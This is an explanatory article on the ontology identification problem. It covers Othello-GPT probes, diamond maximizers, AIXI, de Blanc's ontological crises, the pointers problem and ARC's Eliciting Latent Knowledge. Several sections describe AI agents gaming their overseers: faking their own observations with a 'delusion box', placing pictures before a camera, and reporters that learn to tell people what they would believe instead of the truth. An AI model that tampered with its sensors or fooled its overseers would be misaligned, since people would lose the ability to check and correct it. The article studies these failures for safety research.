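# Alien ontologies in learned world models and the ontology identification problem

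## What is a learned world model, and what would make its concepts alien?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are learned through training rather than set by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, and training scores only that prediction.

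Good prediction often depends on something that isn't in the data. Someone guessing the next entry in a ship's log does better with an estimate of where the ship is, even if the log contains only headings and speeds. The ship's position is then a latent variable, a quantity that a model infers and uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Training a network to predict therefore also puts some pressure on it to infer latent variables. A network's world model is the part of its internal state that tracks the situation behind its inputs and that it uses to predict. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) uses the term in much this sense, and distinguishes it from the world model of reinforcement learning, which is an explicit simulator of how the world will change.

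Every world model has an ontology, which is the set of things, properties and relations into which it divides its subject. Training scores the model's predictions but doesn't specify which ontology it must use to make them. So a network might predict as well as a person, or better, using concepts that no person uses. People might then be unable to read what the network has inferred, or to give it a goal about things that its ontology lacks. The ontology identification problem is the problem of finding, inside a learned model of unknown form, the things that a goal or question is about.

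Researchers look inside a network by examining its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for a given input. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space specifies a weighted sum, with a fixed weight for each number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction, so that a larger sum means the property is more strongly present. To find features, researchers train probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from the activations. A linear probe can only take weighted sums, while a nonlinear probe has an extra layer and can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The difference matters because the network's own layers also begin by taking weighted sums, so the next layer can easily use whatever a linear probe can detect.

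### A board inside a list of moves

The standard example is Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written list of moves shows where each disc was placed but not its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on such lists from 20 million games of random legal moves. Each playable square had its own token, and the network was given no rules, no board, and no information about which squares are adjacent. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorization cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed all games starting with one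 of the four opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, from the training set.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than their rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

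The nonlinear probe may have worked out the board by itself from a record of the moves, an objection that the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. The random network partly answers this objection, since it preserves some information about the moves and the same kind of probe got little out of it. An intervention answers it better by showing that the network uses the information the probe found. Li and colleagues altered the activations in the middle of a computation until the probe reported a different state for one square, let the network finish, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

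About a year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned the claim about nonlinear form by labelling the squares "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. A linear probe for the new labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while one for black and white reached only about 75%. The intervention also became simpler. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 for no intervention, and adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73.

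A short calculation shows how a simple code could look so complicated. If +1 stands for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 also stands for black to move and −1 for white to move, then the colour of a disc is the product of the two numbers, with +1 meaning black and −1 meaning white. No weighted sum of the two numbers classifies all four combinations correctly, so a linear probe for colour fails even when the network clearly represents both. The relative code also suits the task, because the rule for legal moves distinguishes discs only as one's own or the opponent's, so the network can use the same calculation on every turn. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense in hindsight, and take it as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

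Later work has mostly strengthened the revised account. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the probes with a baseline that labels each disc by who placed it, without accounting for flips. That baseline is right about 80% of the squares. The linear black/white probe, at 74%, falls below it and so is no evidence of a board. The linear mine/yours probe, at 99%, closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) shows that the 192 directions (64 squares, three states each) can be rebuilt from a smaller set of parts, one group for the squares and one for their states. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

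### How much of a world model does prediction require?

A network trained to predict the next move in a board game can learn to represent the whole board, even though most of it is irrelevant to that move. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates the training signal into three parts to explain why this happens. The first comes directly from the error on the next move. The second comes from errors on later moves. Later predictions can use activations computed earlier in the game, so an error at move 30 can change what the network stores at move 12. The third arises because the network uses the same weights at every move, so a computation learned where a corner square matters also runs where it doesn't. For squares that don't affect the next move, the first part made no measurable contribution, but the other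 two did. The network still learns those squares, but less reliably than the ones that do affect it.

A world model like this is adequate for its task but patchy. Nanda and colleagues observed that, late in the game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it gets the full board right, presumably by some shortcut. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the behaviour of Othello models by training them further on small new tasks and observing how they generalised. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When the team trained a model to output the board itself, the model often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

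In their other experiment, a network trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. The team then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and fitted formulas to the results. Each sample of solar systems yielded a different formula, and none was Newton's law. Near-perfect prediction is therefore weak evidence that a network has the concepts a physicist would use for the same job. These results do not contradict the probe results on Othello. A probe tests whether information is present, while further training tests which information the network relies on when it is given something new, so Othello-GPT can hold nearly the whole board and still generalise from only part of it.

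### Five ways for a concept to differ

"Alien" covers several situations that have little in common, and Othello supplies examples of most of them.

The mildest kind of difference is the same concept stored in another code. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled square names. They compared the directions for matching features in the two games, using a score on which 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The score was 0.03, no better than chance. After a rotation of the whole space it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The raw score alone would have suggested that the network represented two unrelated boards, when only the code differed. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, is also a difference in code.

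A model's concepts can also differ from ours by describing the same facts in another way. "Mine" and "black" are different concepts, but anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other without loss. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects. One could call that an awkward encoding of distance or the natural quantity to use, since Newton's law uses the square.

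A concept can also match a human one in ordinary cases and differ from it in rare ones. Li and colleagues trained a second network on tournament games between people, and *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises later tests of a network of that type. It may accept a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that leads to the identical board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid. Its concept of a position seems to resemble a player's only in typical tournament play. The network trained on random games, which cover far more unusual positions, did not show this fault.

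People lack some other concepts but could learn them. A simple example is the grouping that Vafa and colleagues found, of all Othello boards that permit the same next moves. Othello players have no name for it, but it can be taught in one sentence. More complex concepts would take longer to teach. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago site, imagines a modern physicist trying to explain electronics to people in the year 500. It speculates that concepts like "dog" will stay recognisable in more advanced systems, because the features people already use to identify dogs may be the best ones available, while theoretical and mathematical concepts will change, as human ones have.

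Finally, a network might have concepts that no person could learn. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024) describes the reverse case, in which a faithful translation of a human concept into a system's internal language might be too long to fit in the system. A network's concept could likewise be too long to fit in a human mind. Othello provides no example of such a concept, but it does give a reason for caution, because a failed translation looks the same whether the concept is beyond human reach or the researcher has chosen the wrong labels. In 2022 the network's representation of the board looked irreducibly nonlinear, but it turned out to be linear once the two colours were relabelled.

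Which of these matter depends on what people want from the network. To oversee it, people need to translate its concepts into human ones, and to set its goals, they need to translate human concepts into the network's. Either translation can fail even if the other succeeds.

Differences of code or description obstruct both jobs until someone finds the translation, and cause little trouble after that. A careless check can still produce the wrong translation. For example, a researcher who checked the "mine" direction only on black's turns might label it "black", and a goal attached to that label would favour the wrong player on white's turns.

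A concept whose boundary differs from the human one only in rare cases is worse, especially for goals, because it passes every test on ordinary examples and the error appears only in untested circumstances. Concepts that people have not yet learned weaken oversight until people learn them. They need not spoil a goal, because a network can have extra concepts and the human one as well. Concepts that people cannot learn would put part of the network's reasoning permanently beyond direct inspection, and goal-setting would also fail if they had replaced the human concepts rather than been added to them.

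Researchers disagree about how alien a learned world model's concepts would be. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that the contents of a large network are very likely "incredibly alien" and would translate poorly into human thinking even if people could see past the raw numbers. In a later comment, he allowed that an advanced AI might well have recognisable thoughts about electrons. He expected the large differences to be in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, such as human values.

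Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of only about 10 to 20%. He leans towards the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world lends itself to certain summaries, that many kinds of mind learn them, and that most human concepts are among them. He writes that if this hypothesis basically fails, a 99% probability of doom seems entirely reasonable to him.

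## Why is it hard to point a goal at something inside a learned model?

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) sets a problem in giving an AI system a goal that doesn't involve human values, so their vagueness and complexity can't explain the difficulty of solving it. The task is to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. A history of the universe gets a higher score the longer its carbon atoms spend bonded in this way.

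If the task is still hard, neither complicated values nor a lack of computing power can explain why. A simplified version also puts the agent's computer outside the universe it acts on and leaves out other agents like it, so the agent never has to reason about itself. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining difficulty is then plausibly just ontology identification.

The fullest treatment is *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started to explain such topics. It distinguishes two kinds of ignorance. People might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they might know that but not how to find diamonds inside the agent's model.

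### An agent that can pursue only its inputs

The usual starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a webcam frame, and a number called the reward. Its hypotheses are all the programs that take its actions as input and return a sequence of percepts. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and AIXI drops any program that has mispredicted a percept. It then chooses the action with the highest future reward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight.

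AIXI can maximise the reward because every program outputs it in the same agreed format, but there is no agreed format for what goes on inside a program, and so no general rule for getting a number of diamonds from an arbitrary one. One program might simulate the room atom by atom, and another might work in a way that nobody would recognise as a description of a room. Arbital gives the extreme case of a program that simulates an entire universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and spends its time guessing AIXI's next percept. To count diamonds with that program, a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for the agent to maximise) would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if those thoughts included an estimate of how much diamond there is in AIXI's surroundings.

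Getting rid of the reward doesn't remove the limitation. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replaced AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function and proved that an optimal policy still exists. Continuity here means roughly that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. But their utility functions score histories of actions and percepts, so two worlds that produce the same history must get the same utility, even if one contains a diamond and the other a good fake.

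A programmer might settle for asking for pictures of diamonds, but AIXI could get them more easily by taking control of its own webcam, perhaps by building a machine to hold pictures in front of it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) recounts a formal version of this argument by Ring and Orseau, who add to the agent's world a "delusion box" that can rewrite its observations before it receives them. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, that it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). The agent therefore expects more reward from using the box whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent only has to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and by exploring it can become much surer than that.

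Hibbard proposes defining utility on the agent's model instead of its observations. The idea comes from everyday life, where a dog owner who can neither see nor hear her dogs is content because she believes they are resting in the kitchen. In the formal version, the agent finds the most probable model of its history h, considers each possible sequence z of the model's hidden states, and computes u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z), summing over z. The agent then gains no utility by faking its observations, provided that its model represents the faking.

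However, when programmers write the utility function, nobody yet knows what the learned model will look like. Hibbard therefore proposes that they supply specifications, such as text descriptions or images of the things that matter, and that the agent search its model for matching structures. He acknowledges that there may be no match, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. This approach rightly defines the goal in terms of the model, but finding the matching structures is itself the ontology identification problem.

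### A universe made only of atoms

One response is to allow only hypotheses that people can read. Arbital describes programmers who know the physics of about 1900, which includes atoms and chemical bonds but not nuclei. Their agent, AIXI-atomic, considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Each simulated atom is a record with a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short program can measure the diamond in any hypothesis by counting the carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent also has a known rule for converting simulated light on its webcam into percepts, so it can check each simulated universe against what it observes.

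Here the programmers have stated the goal perfectly, but the physics is wrong. After the agent observes some quantum experiments, no universe of simple atoms accounts for them directly. But classical atoms can make up a computer that simulates quantum physics, and the simplest hypothesis that still fits is a universe containing an enormous computer of this kind, which controls what the webcam shows. People would find this absurd and would sooner revise their idea of an atom. AIXI-atomic can't do that, because it has no hypotheses with any other physics.

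AIXI-atomic would then try to maximise diamond in the universe around the imaginary computer. Under its hypothesis, the diamonds in our universe would only be data in that computer's memory, so they wouldn't count. No one knows what the agent would do.

AIXI-atomic acts just like an agent that knows all about quantum universes but is indifferent to them. An agent compares actions by expected utility, the sum over possible universes of probability times utility. A universe with probability zero adds nothing to any action's total, and a universe whose utility is the same whatever happens in it adds the same amount to every total, so neither can affect the choice. In Arbital's metaphor, AIXI-atomic cares only about diamonds whose carbon is a basic ingredient of reality, and our universe contains no such diamonds.

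The programmers instead wanted the agent to conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and to go on counting diamonds under the new description. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. Adding quantum mechanics to the agent's hypotheses would fix this example, but later discoveries in physics may cause the same problem. Trouble is more likely to come from a change in representation, since an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything more fundamental than quarks. The problem arises even in Othello-GPT, which represents discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, so anyone with a goal about black discs would have to restate it in those terms.

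Rebinding also involves value judgements. An agent that valued carbon before it knew about neutrons will discover that a few carbon atoms, carbon-14, have two more neutrons than the usual carbon-12. They form the same bonds, but they are heavier and eventually decay into nitrogen. The original goal doesn't specify whether to count these atoms, because whoever wrote it had never heard of neutrons. The agent could learn everything about the physics of carbon-14 and still not know whether to count it. Yudkowsky's definition settles the question by stipulating "any number of neutrons", but he could do that only because he already knew the question existed.

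Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone might know all the relevant facts about chimpanzee brains, including the similar architecture, the smaller frontal cortex and the lack of recursive language, and still have to decide how much chimpanzees matter. The question hardly comes up as long as people think of minds as indivisible wholes. Once they describe minds by their parts, any rule that translates "person" into those parts will include or exclude chimpanzees, even if nobody considered them when writing it. The article suggests separating this question from the formal one of how an agent would rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope. That seems sensible, but someone still has to find the edge cases and decide them.

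### What blocks the proposed repairs

AIXI's hypotheses can describe anything but are unreadable. Arbital proposes looking for a language that is just as general but has readable parts, since AIXI-atomic's readable hypotheses are too narrow. Its admittedly unrealistic example is the dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which influence which from one moment to the next. "The cause of this picture" has no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program, but in such a network one can follow the arrows back from the webcam. The hope is that the simplest network that fits the evidence will already have a category for diamond. Programmers could then find that category through its effects on the webcam, or by its description as something bonded in a tetrahedral pattern to four similar things. They could rerun the search whenever the model changed.

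However, a language that can describe any environment can also describe a computer running an unreadable program, so the problem of the atomic computer returns. If such a computer is the simplest account of the evidence, the readable variables will describe the computer, and the diamonds will be somewhere in its memory. Searching by description also requires programmers to guess in advance how the model would represent a diamond. Following the arrows has a stranger weakness, which Arbital credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A distant superintelligence could run many simulations of the agent, all with the same webcam images. If the agent could predict this and couldn't tell itself apart from the simulations, the most probable cause of its images would be whatever the superintelligence chose.

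Readable world models exist on a small scale. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games that come without instructions. The agent starts with a list of the actions it can take but no information about what they do. It works out which objects the game contains, along with their types, properties and relations, and records its theory of the game in natural language and Python code. A person could read such a theory and look for the entry they wanted. But people designed these games, so a vocabulary of objects and types was likely to suit them, and we can't assume it would suit the physical world.

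Another idea is to copy the way people switch between levels of description. An engineer thinks about wings when working out lift and about atoms when choosing an alloy. If a model had linked levels like these, and the goal were attached to the level of diamonds and bonds, a discovery about nuclei would change the level below and might leave the goal unchanged. But this approach needs a theory of probability for models with several levels, and when the Arbital article appeared, nobody had proposed one, even for an agent with infinite computing power. The article suggests starting with only two levels, perhaps using half adders, which are circuits that add two binary digits.

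The agent could also ask its programmers what counts as a diamond, but it would first have to find them, and "programmer" is another term in an ontology that may change. An agent that defines its programmers as made of carbon atoms might fail to find them in a world of quantum fields. Defining them by an input channel, as whoever types at a certain keyboard, makes them easy to find but brings back the problem of the faked pictures, since the agent could do the typing itself.

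Arbital treats the problem as fairly manageable in practice. Programmers can repair the goal by hand if they can review changes to the model quickly enough, or if routine changes don't affect the model's important levels. This is easier with an AI that only carries out orders and lets them modify it. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis, similarly argues that the problem had not yet troubled engineers because they could still intervene manually. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2016, because the largest networks contain far more than anyone has examined.

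Christiano objected to the whole setup in a comment on the Arbital article. He thought defining "diamond" or "programmer" by hand in a fixed ontology was an obvious dead end, and that the diamond example only made it tempting. He argued that a realistic agent would learn what the words refer to from its percepts, and that if its physics changed, it could relearn the meaning of "programmer" the same way it first learned it. He reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made the same response, and that people at MIRI, when pressed, retreated to a subtler argument that he had never seen in print. He accepted that there was some real problem about getting agents to care about things in the world.

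The objection seems right that nobody has to write a definition by hand, since language models use the word "diamond" competently without one. But a learner gets all its examples as percepts, and "diamond" and "looks like a diamond on the webcam" fit the same examples until somebody makes a convincing fake. Someone still has to ensure that the goal refers to diamonds and not to how they look on the webcam. The same difficulty arises when people train a network to answer questions about what it knows.

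### Translating a goal between two models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a formula for utility rebinding in a small class of models. The later Arbital article overlooks this paper when it states that nobody had a candidate formula. De Blanc coined the term "ontological crisis" for the state of an agent that has replaced its ontology and finds that its goal, stated in the old one, may no longer be well defined. In his example, an agent that knows classical physics must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may not include atoms. People go through something similar. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who loses her faith, still wants to help the poor, and has to find a new basis for wanting to.

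De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the previous state and are given by a matrix Tˣ. The agent then receives a signal with probabilities that depend on the new state and are given by a matrix A. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have different states but the same actions and signals, because the agent's body hasn't changed.

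The method is to look for two maps. One, φ, turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old model. The other, φ⁻¹, goes from old to new, and despite its name it need not be an exact inverse. φ has to run from new to old because the old utility function U can score only old states. To score a new state, the agent translates it into old terms and takes the expected score of the result, so the new utility function is the composition U ∘ φ.

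With good maps, each model can stand in for the other. To predict what action x does in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, apply x there and translate back. In matrix form this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should come close to T₁ˣ. The same should hold with the models swapped, and a state should produce the same signals as its translation. De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when the approximation q equals the true distribution p and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. He adds up the divergences for all the states and looks for the maps that minimise

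Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two signal terms, which makes the matrix dimensions disagree. The version here follows his description in words.)

He tried this on a corridor. At first the agent's model has four places in a row. The agent can step left or right, stays where it is if it walks into an end wall, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them by small steps, and the best of ten runs produced this φ:

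| Place in the new model | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The signals identify the two ends. The three inner places look the same to the agent, so only the movement terms distinguish them, and the middle place, which has no counterpart, splits almost evenly. The old goal gave a utility of 1 to old place 4 and 0 to everything else. The translated goal, shown in the last column, gives 1 to new place 5 and 0 to everything else. The agent should therefore walk to the right end, which is what most people would have said.

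The reverse map, φ⁻¹, is less tidy. It sends old place 2 to new place 2 with probability 0.715 and to the middle with probability 0.270, and old place 3 to new place 4 with probability 0.715 and to the middle with probability 0.283. The spread comes from using KL divergence. In the new model, a step right from place 2 leads to the middle. The detour through the old model goes from old place 2 to old place 3 and then back to the new model. If φ⁻¹ never sent old place 3 to the middle, the true outcome would have probability zero and the total divergence would be infinite.

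De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it, but this overstates the result. Old places 2 and 3 return to themselves with a probability of about 0.85, while the new middle place does so with a probability of only 0.276. Translation also makes predictions less accurate. A step right from the middle always leads to place 4, but going through the old model gives place 4 a probability of 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and gives the right end nearly 0.50. The goal is preserved because it concerned an end, and φ is exact at the ends.

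If the goal had been to stand at old place 3, one step short of the right end, new place 4 would have been worth 1 and the middle 0.496 (third column). The agent would then regard the middle as about half as good as success because of a rule about prediction, not because anyone had decided it should. The same rule would presumably count carbon-14 as carbon because it bonds like carbon, which may or may not be what the programmers wanted.

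De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it isn't tractable for large ontologies. Even in the corridor, where φ has only 20 entries, the search found several local optima, maps that no small change improves but that aren't the best available. An Othello board has 64 squares that can each be black, white or empty, which gives 3⁶⁴ or about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements, far too many for a table with an entry for each. He also leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors have changed. A more basic obstacle for learned networks is that the method starts from two complete lists of states and their transition probabilities, and a network's weights contain no such list in readable form. Extracting one would already solve much of the identification problem.

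Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems that need different tools. The corridor example involves a change of granularity, in which the new model describes the same thing in finer detail. Other goals stop fitting the model because the context changes, or because their object never existed. For example, an agent might be trying to find somebody's sister and then learn that this person has no sister, in which case a map between states can't determine what the agent should do next.

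### Goals that live in someone else's model

De Blanc's agent translates between its own two models, but when people give an AI system a goal, the old model is in their heads. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, observes that people's values are mostly a function of latent variables in their own world models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Values aren't about sense data, because people want others to be happy and not merely to look happy. Nor are they about the world's complete microscopic state, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Wentworth notes that latent variables feel like pointers to real things to the person whose model contains them. The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, they correspond to, if any.

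Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner who chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility u(X), where X stands for the variables in the person's world model. The person's behaviour depends only on this expected value, but they want u to be high at the true values of X, which they may never learn. For example, someone might want a person who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether they are.

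Several familiar failures have the same source. If an AI system shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds, they will rank a world low when they notice a mass grave, and they will mostly learn of the grave from pictures of news reports. The system may then learn to favour worlds in which killings stay out of the news. This is the problem of the diamond pictures again, with a person in place of the webcam. Asking people to rank the system's actions doesn't solve it, because they can't foresee all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern one. Observing people's choices doesn't solve it either, because most people's choices never affect most strangers, so we can't infer from them how much people value those strangers' happiness.

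In other cases the variable doesn't correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. A system could adopt this person's world model, but it would then inherit the ghosts along with every other mistake in the model, and would predict badly. A better model would contain nothing for the goal to refer to. Wentworth doesn't think every concept has this problem. Trees are a pattern that recurs in many places, and even an alien mind could notice that examining one tree yields information about others. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to specify when two models must share a variable like that.

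Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, points out that the absence of ghosts needn't cause any difficulty, because if there are no ghosts, none of them are unhappy. The difficulty comes when people's other values depend on the ghosts. He imagines people who are honest and diligent in order to please the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might stay honest and drop the ghosts, abandon whatever the ghosts had justified, or reconsider their values one at a time. They might not trust their own first reaction, so a system that accurately predicted that reaction and acted on it could still wrong them. Like the carbon-14 question, this one requires a value judgement that the old goal didn't contain, but with far more at stake.

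Demski's other example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists believe it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. He asks what an AI system should do if it had only the second, more detailed account, and people wanted to be rid of depression but couldn't keep that account in mind. It shouldn't aim to convince them that depression is gone, and it would do worse if it used their model. Under Wentworth's approach, the system would look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and wants the system to fail gracefully when it doesn't. De Blanc's method doesn't provide for this, because the agent adopts the best pair of maps its search finds, however bad that pair is. The agent could refuse to act when the total divergence is too high, but de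 Blanc doesn't suggest a threshold.

Demski would rather let people judge the system's model using their own concepts. The system needs to give an estimate of depression that people have good reason to think tracks the truth, even if it has no variable for depression. People might come to trust this estimate more than their own, as they might trust an outstanding psychiatrist. The target has to be the truth as people conceive of it, rather than their own estimates, because a system could match those just by fooling them. This approach doesn't need an exact translation between the two ontologies, but it depends heavily on people being able to tell a system that understands depression from one that is good at seeming to.

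Work from 2026 has produced a clearer standard for translating goals but no general method. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) examines which changes to the way a goal is written preserve its meaning, which is roughly how the goal ranks possible policies. One known case is reward shaping, which gives an agent extra rewards along the way to a distant goal. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that this preserves the ranking if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is a difference of potentials, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Over a whole run the intermediate terms cancel, and what remains depends only on the starting state, so it is the same for every policy. Extra rewards of other forms may change which behaviour is best. By this standard, a rebound goal is correct if it ranks policies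 as the original did. The standard can't be applied to carbon-14 or a world without ghosts, because the original goal provides no ranking for those cases.

*Constituting What Counts* (2026) abandons the search for one right ontology. Drawing on the philosophers Husserl, Heidegger and Dreyfus, it argues that people and AI systems each build a picture of the world from their own perspective. It proposes that designers create a meeting point for the two pictures, so that what a system reasons about stays constrained by what people care about. A meeting point would need fewer shared terms than a full translation, but someone would still have to establish that the person and the system applied each term to the same things.

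## How would a mismatch of concepts defeat human oversight?

If people can't state a goal in a network's own terms, they could let the network help choose plans, ask it what each plan would do, and reject the bad ones. This works only if the network's answers stay true in cases that people can't check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a network to give such answers.

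Their example again involves a diamond, but here the AI system only has to guard it, in a vault with a camera and many devices for stopping thieves. The core of the system is a predictor, a network that takes the recent video and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video that would follow. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating.

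Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge plans by the video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture in front of the camera, can then get a top rating. More cameras would help, but a better planner might fool those too, and ARC wants a method that works in the worst case.

To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond because of the picture, the predictor has to take the picture into account, so its activations should contain information about the tampering. People could therefore train a reporter, an extra output that reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The obvious training data are cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI might operate the vault and tamper with the camera so crudely that anyone would notice. People would hope that a reporter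 trained on these cases also answers truthfully in cases where they are unsure.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each model the vault with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables and arrows, like the one in Arbital's proposal for readable hypotheses, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Inference uses the rules of probability to calculate, from the values of some variables, how likely each value of the others is. A real network would be messier, but a method meant for the worst case has to work in this simpler case too.

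Both nets include the video and the actions, but their other variables may differ. People might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. Here it would search the points for the diamond and report which of the human locations contains it. A human simulator instead takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and infers what a person who saw them would conclude. If z stands for the values of the predictor's hidden variables, v for the video, a for the actions and h for a human variable, the translator computes h = f(z), while the simulator picks the value of h with the highest P(h | v, a) in the human net.

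Their answers to the question of whether the diamond is still in the vault compare as follows:

| Case | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after crude tampering that the person notices | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering that the person misses, during training | Yes | No | Yes |
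| A robber takes it after tampering that no person could detect, after training | None | No | Yes |

The training loss depends only on how well the answers match the labels. In the first three cases both reporters match every label, so the loss does not favour either. If the labellers ever make the mistake in the fourth case, the simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Nobody can label the last case, which is the one that matters for safety. If training has produced the simulator, the search procedure will again favour plans that fool people.

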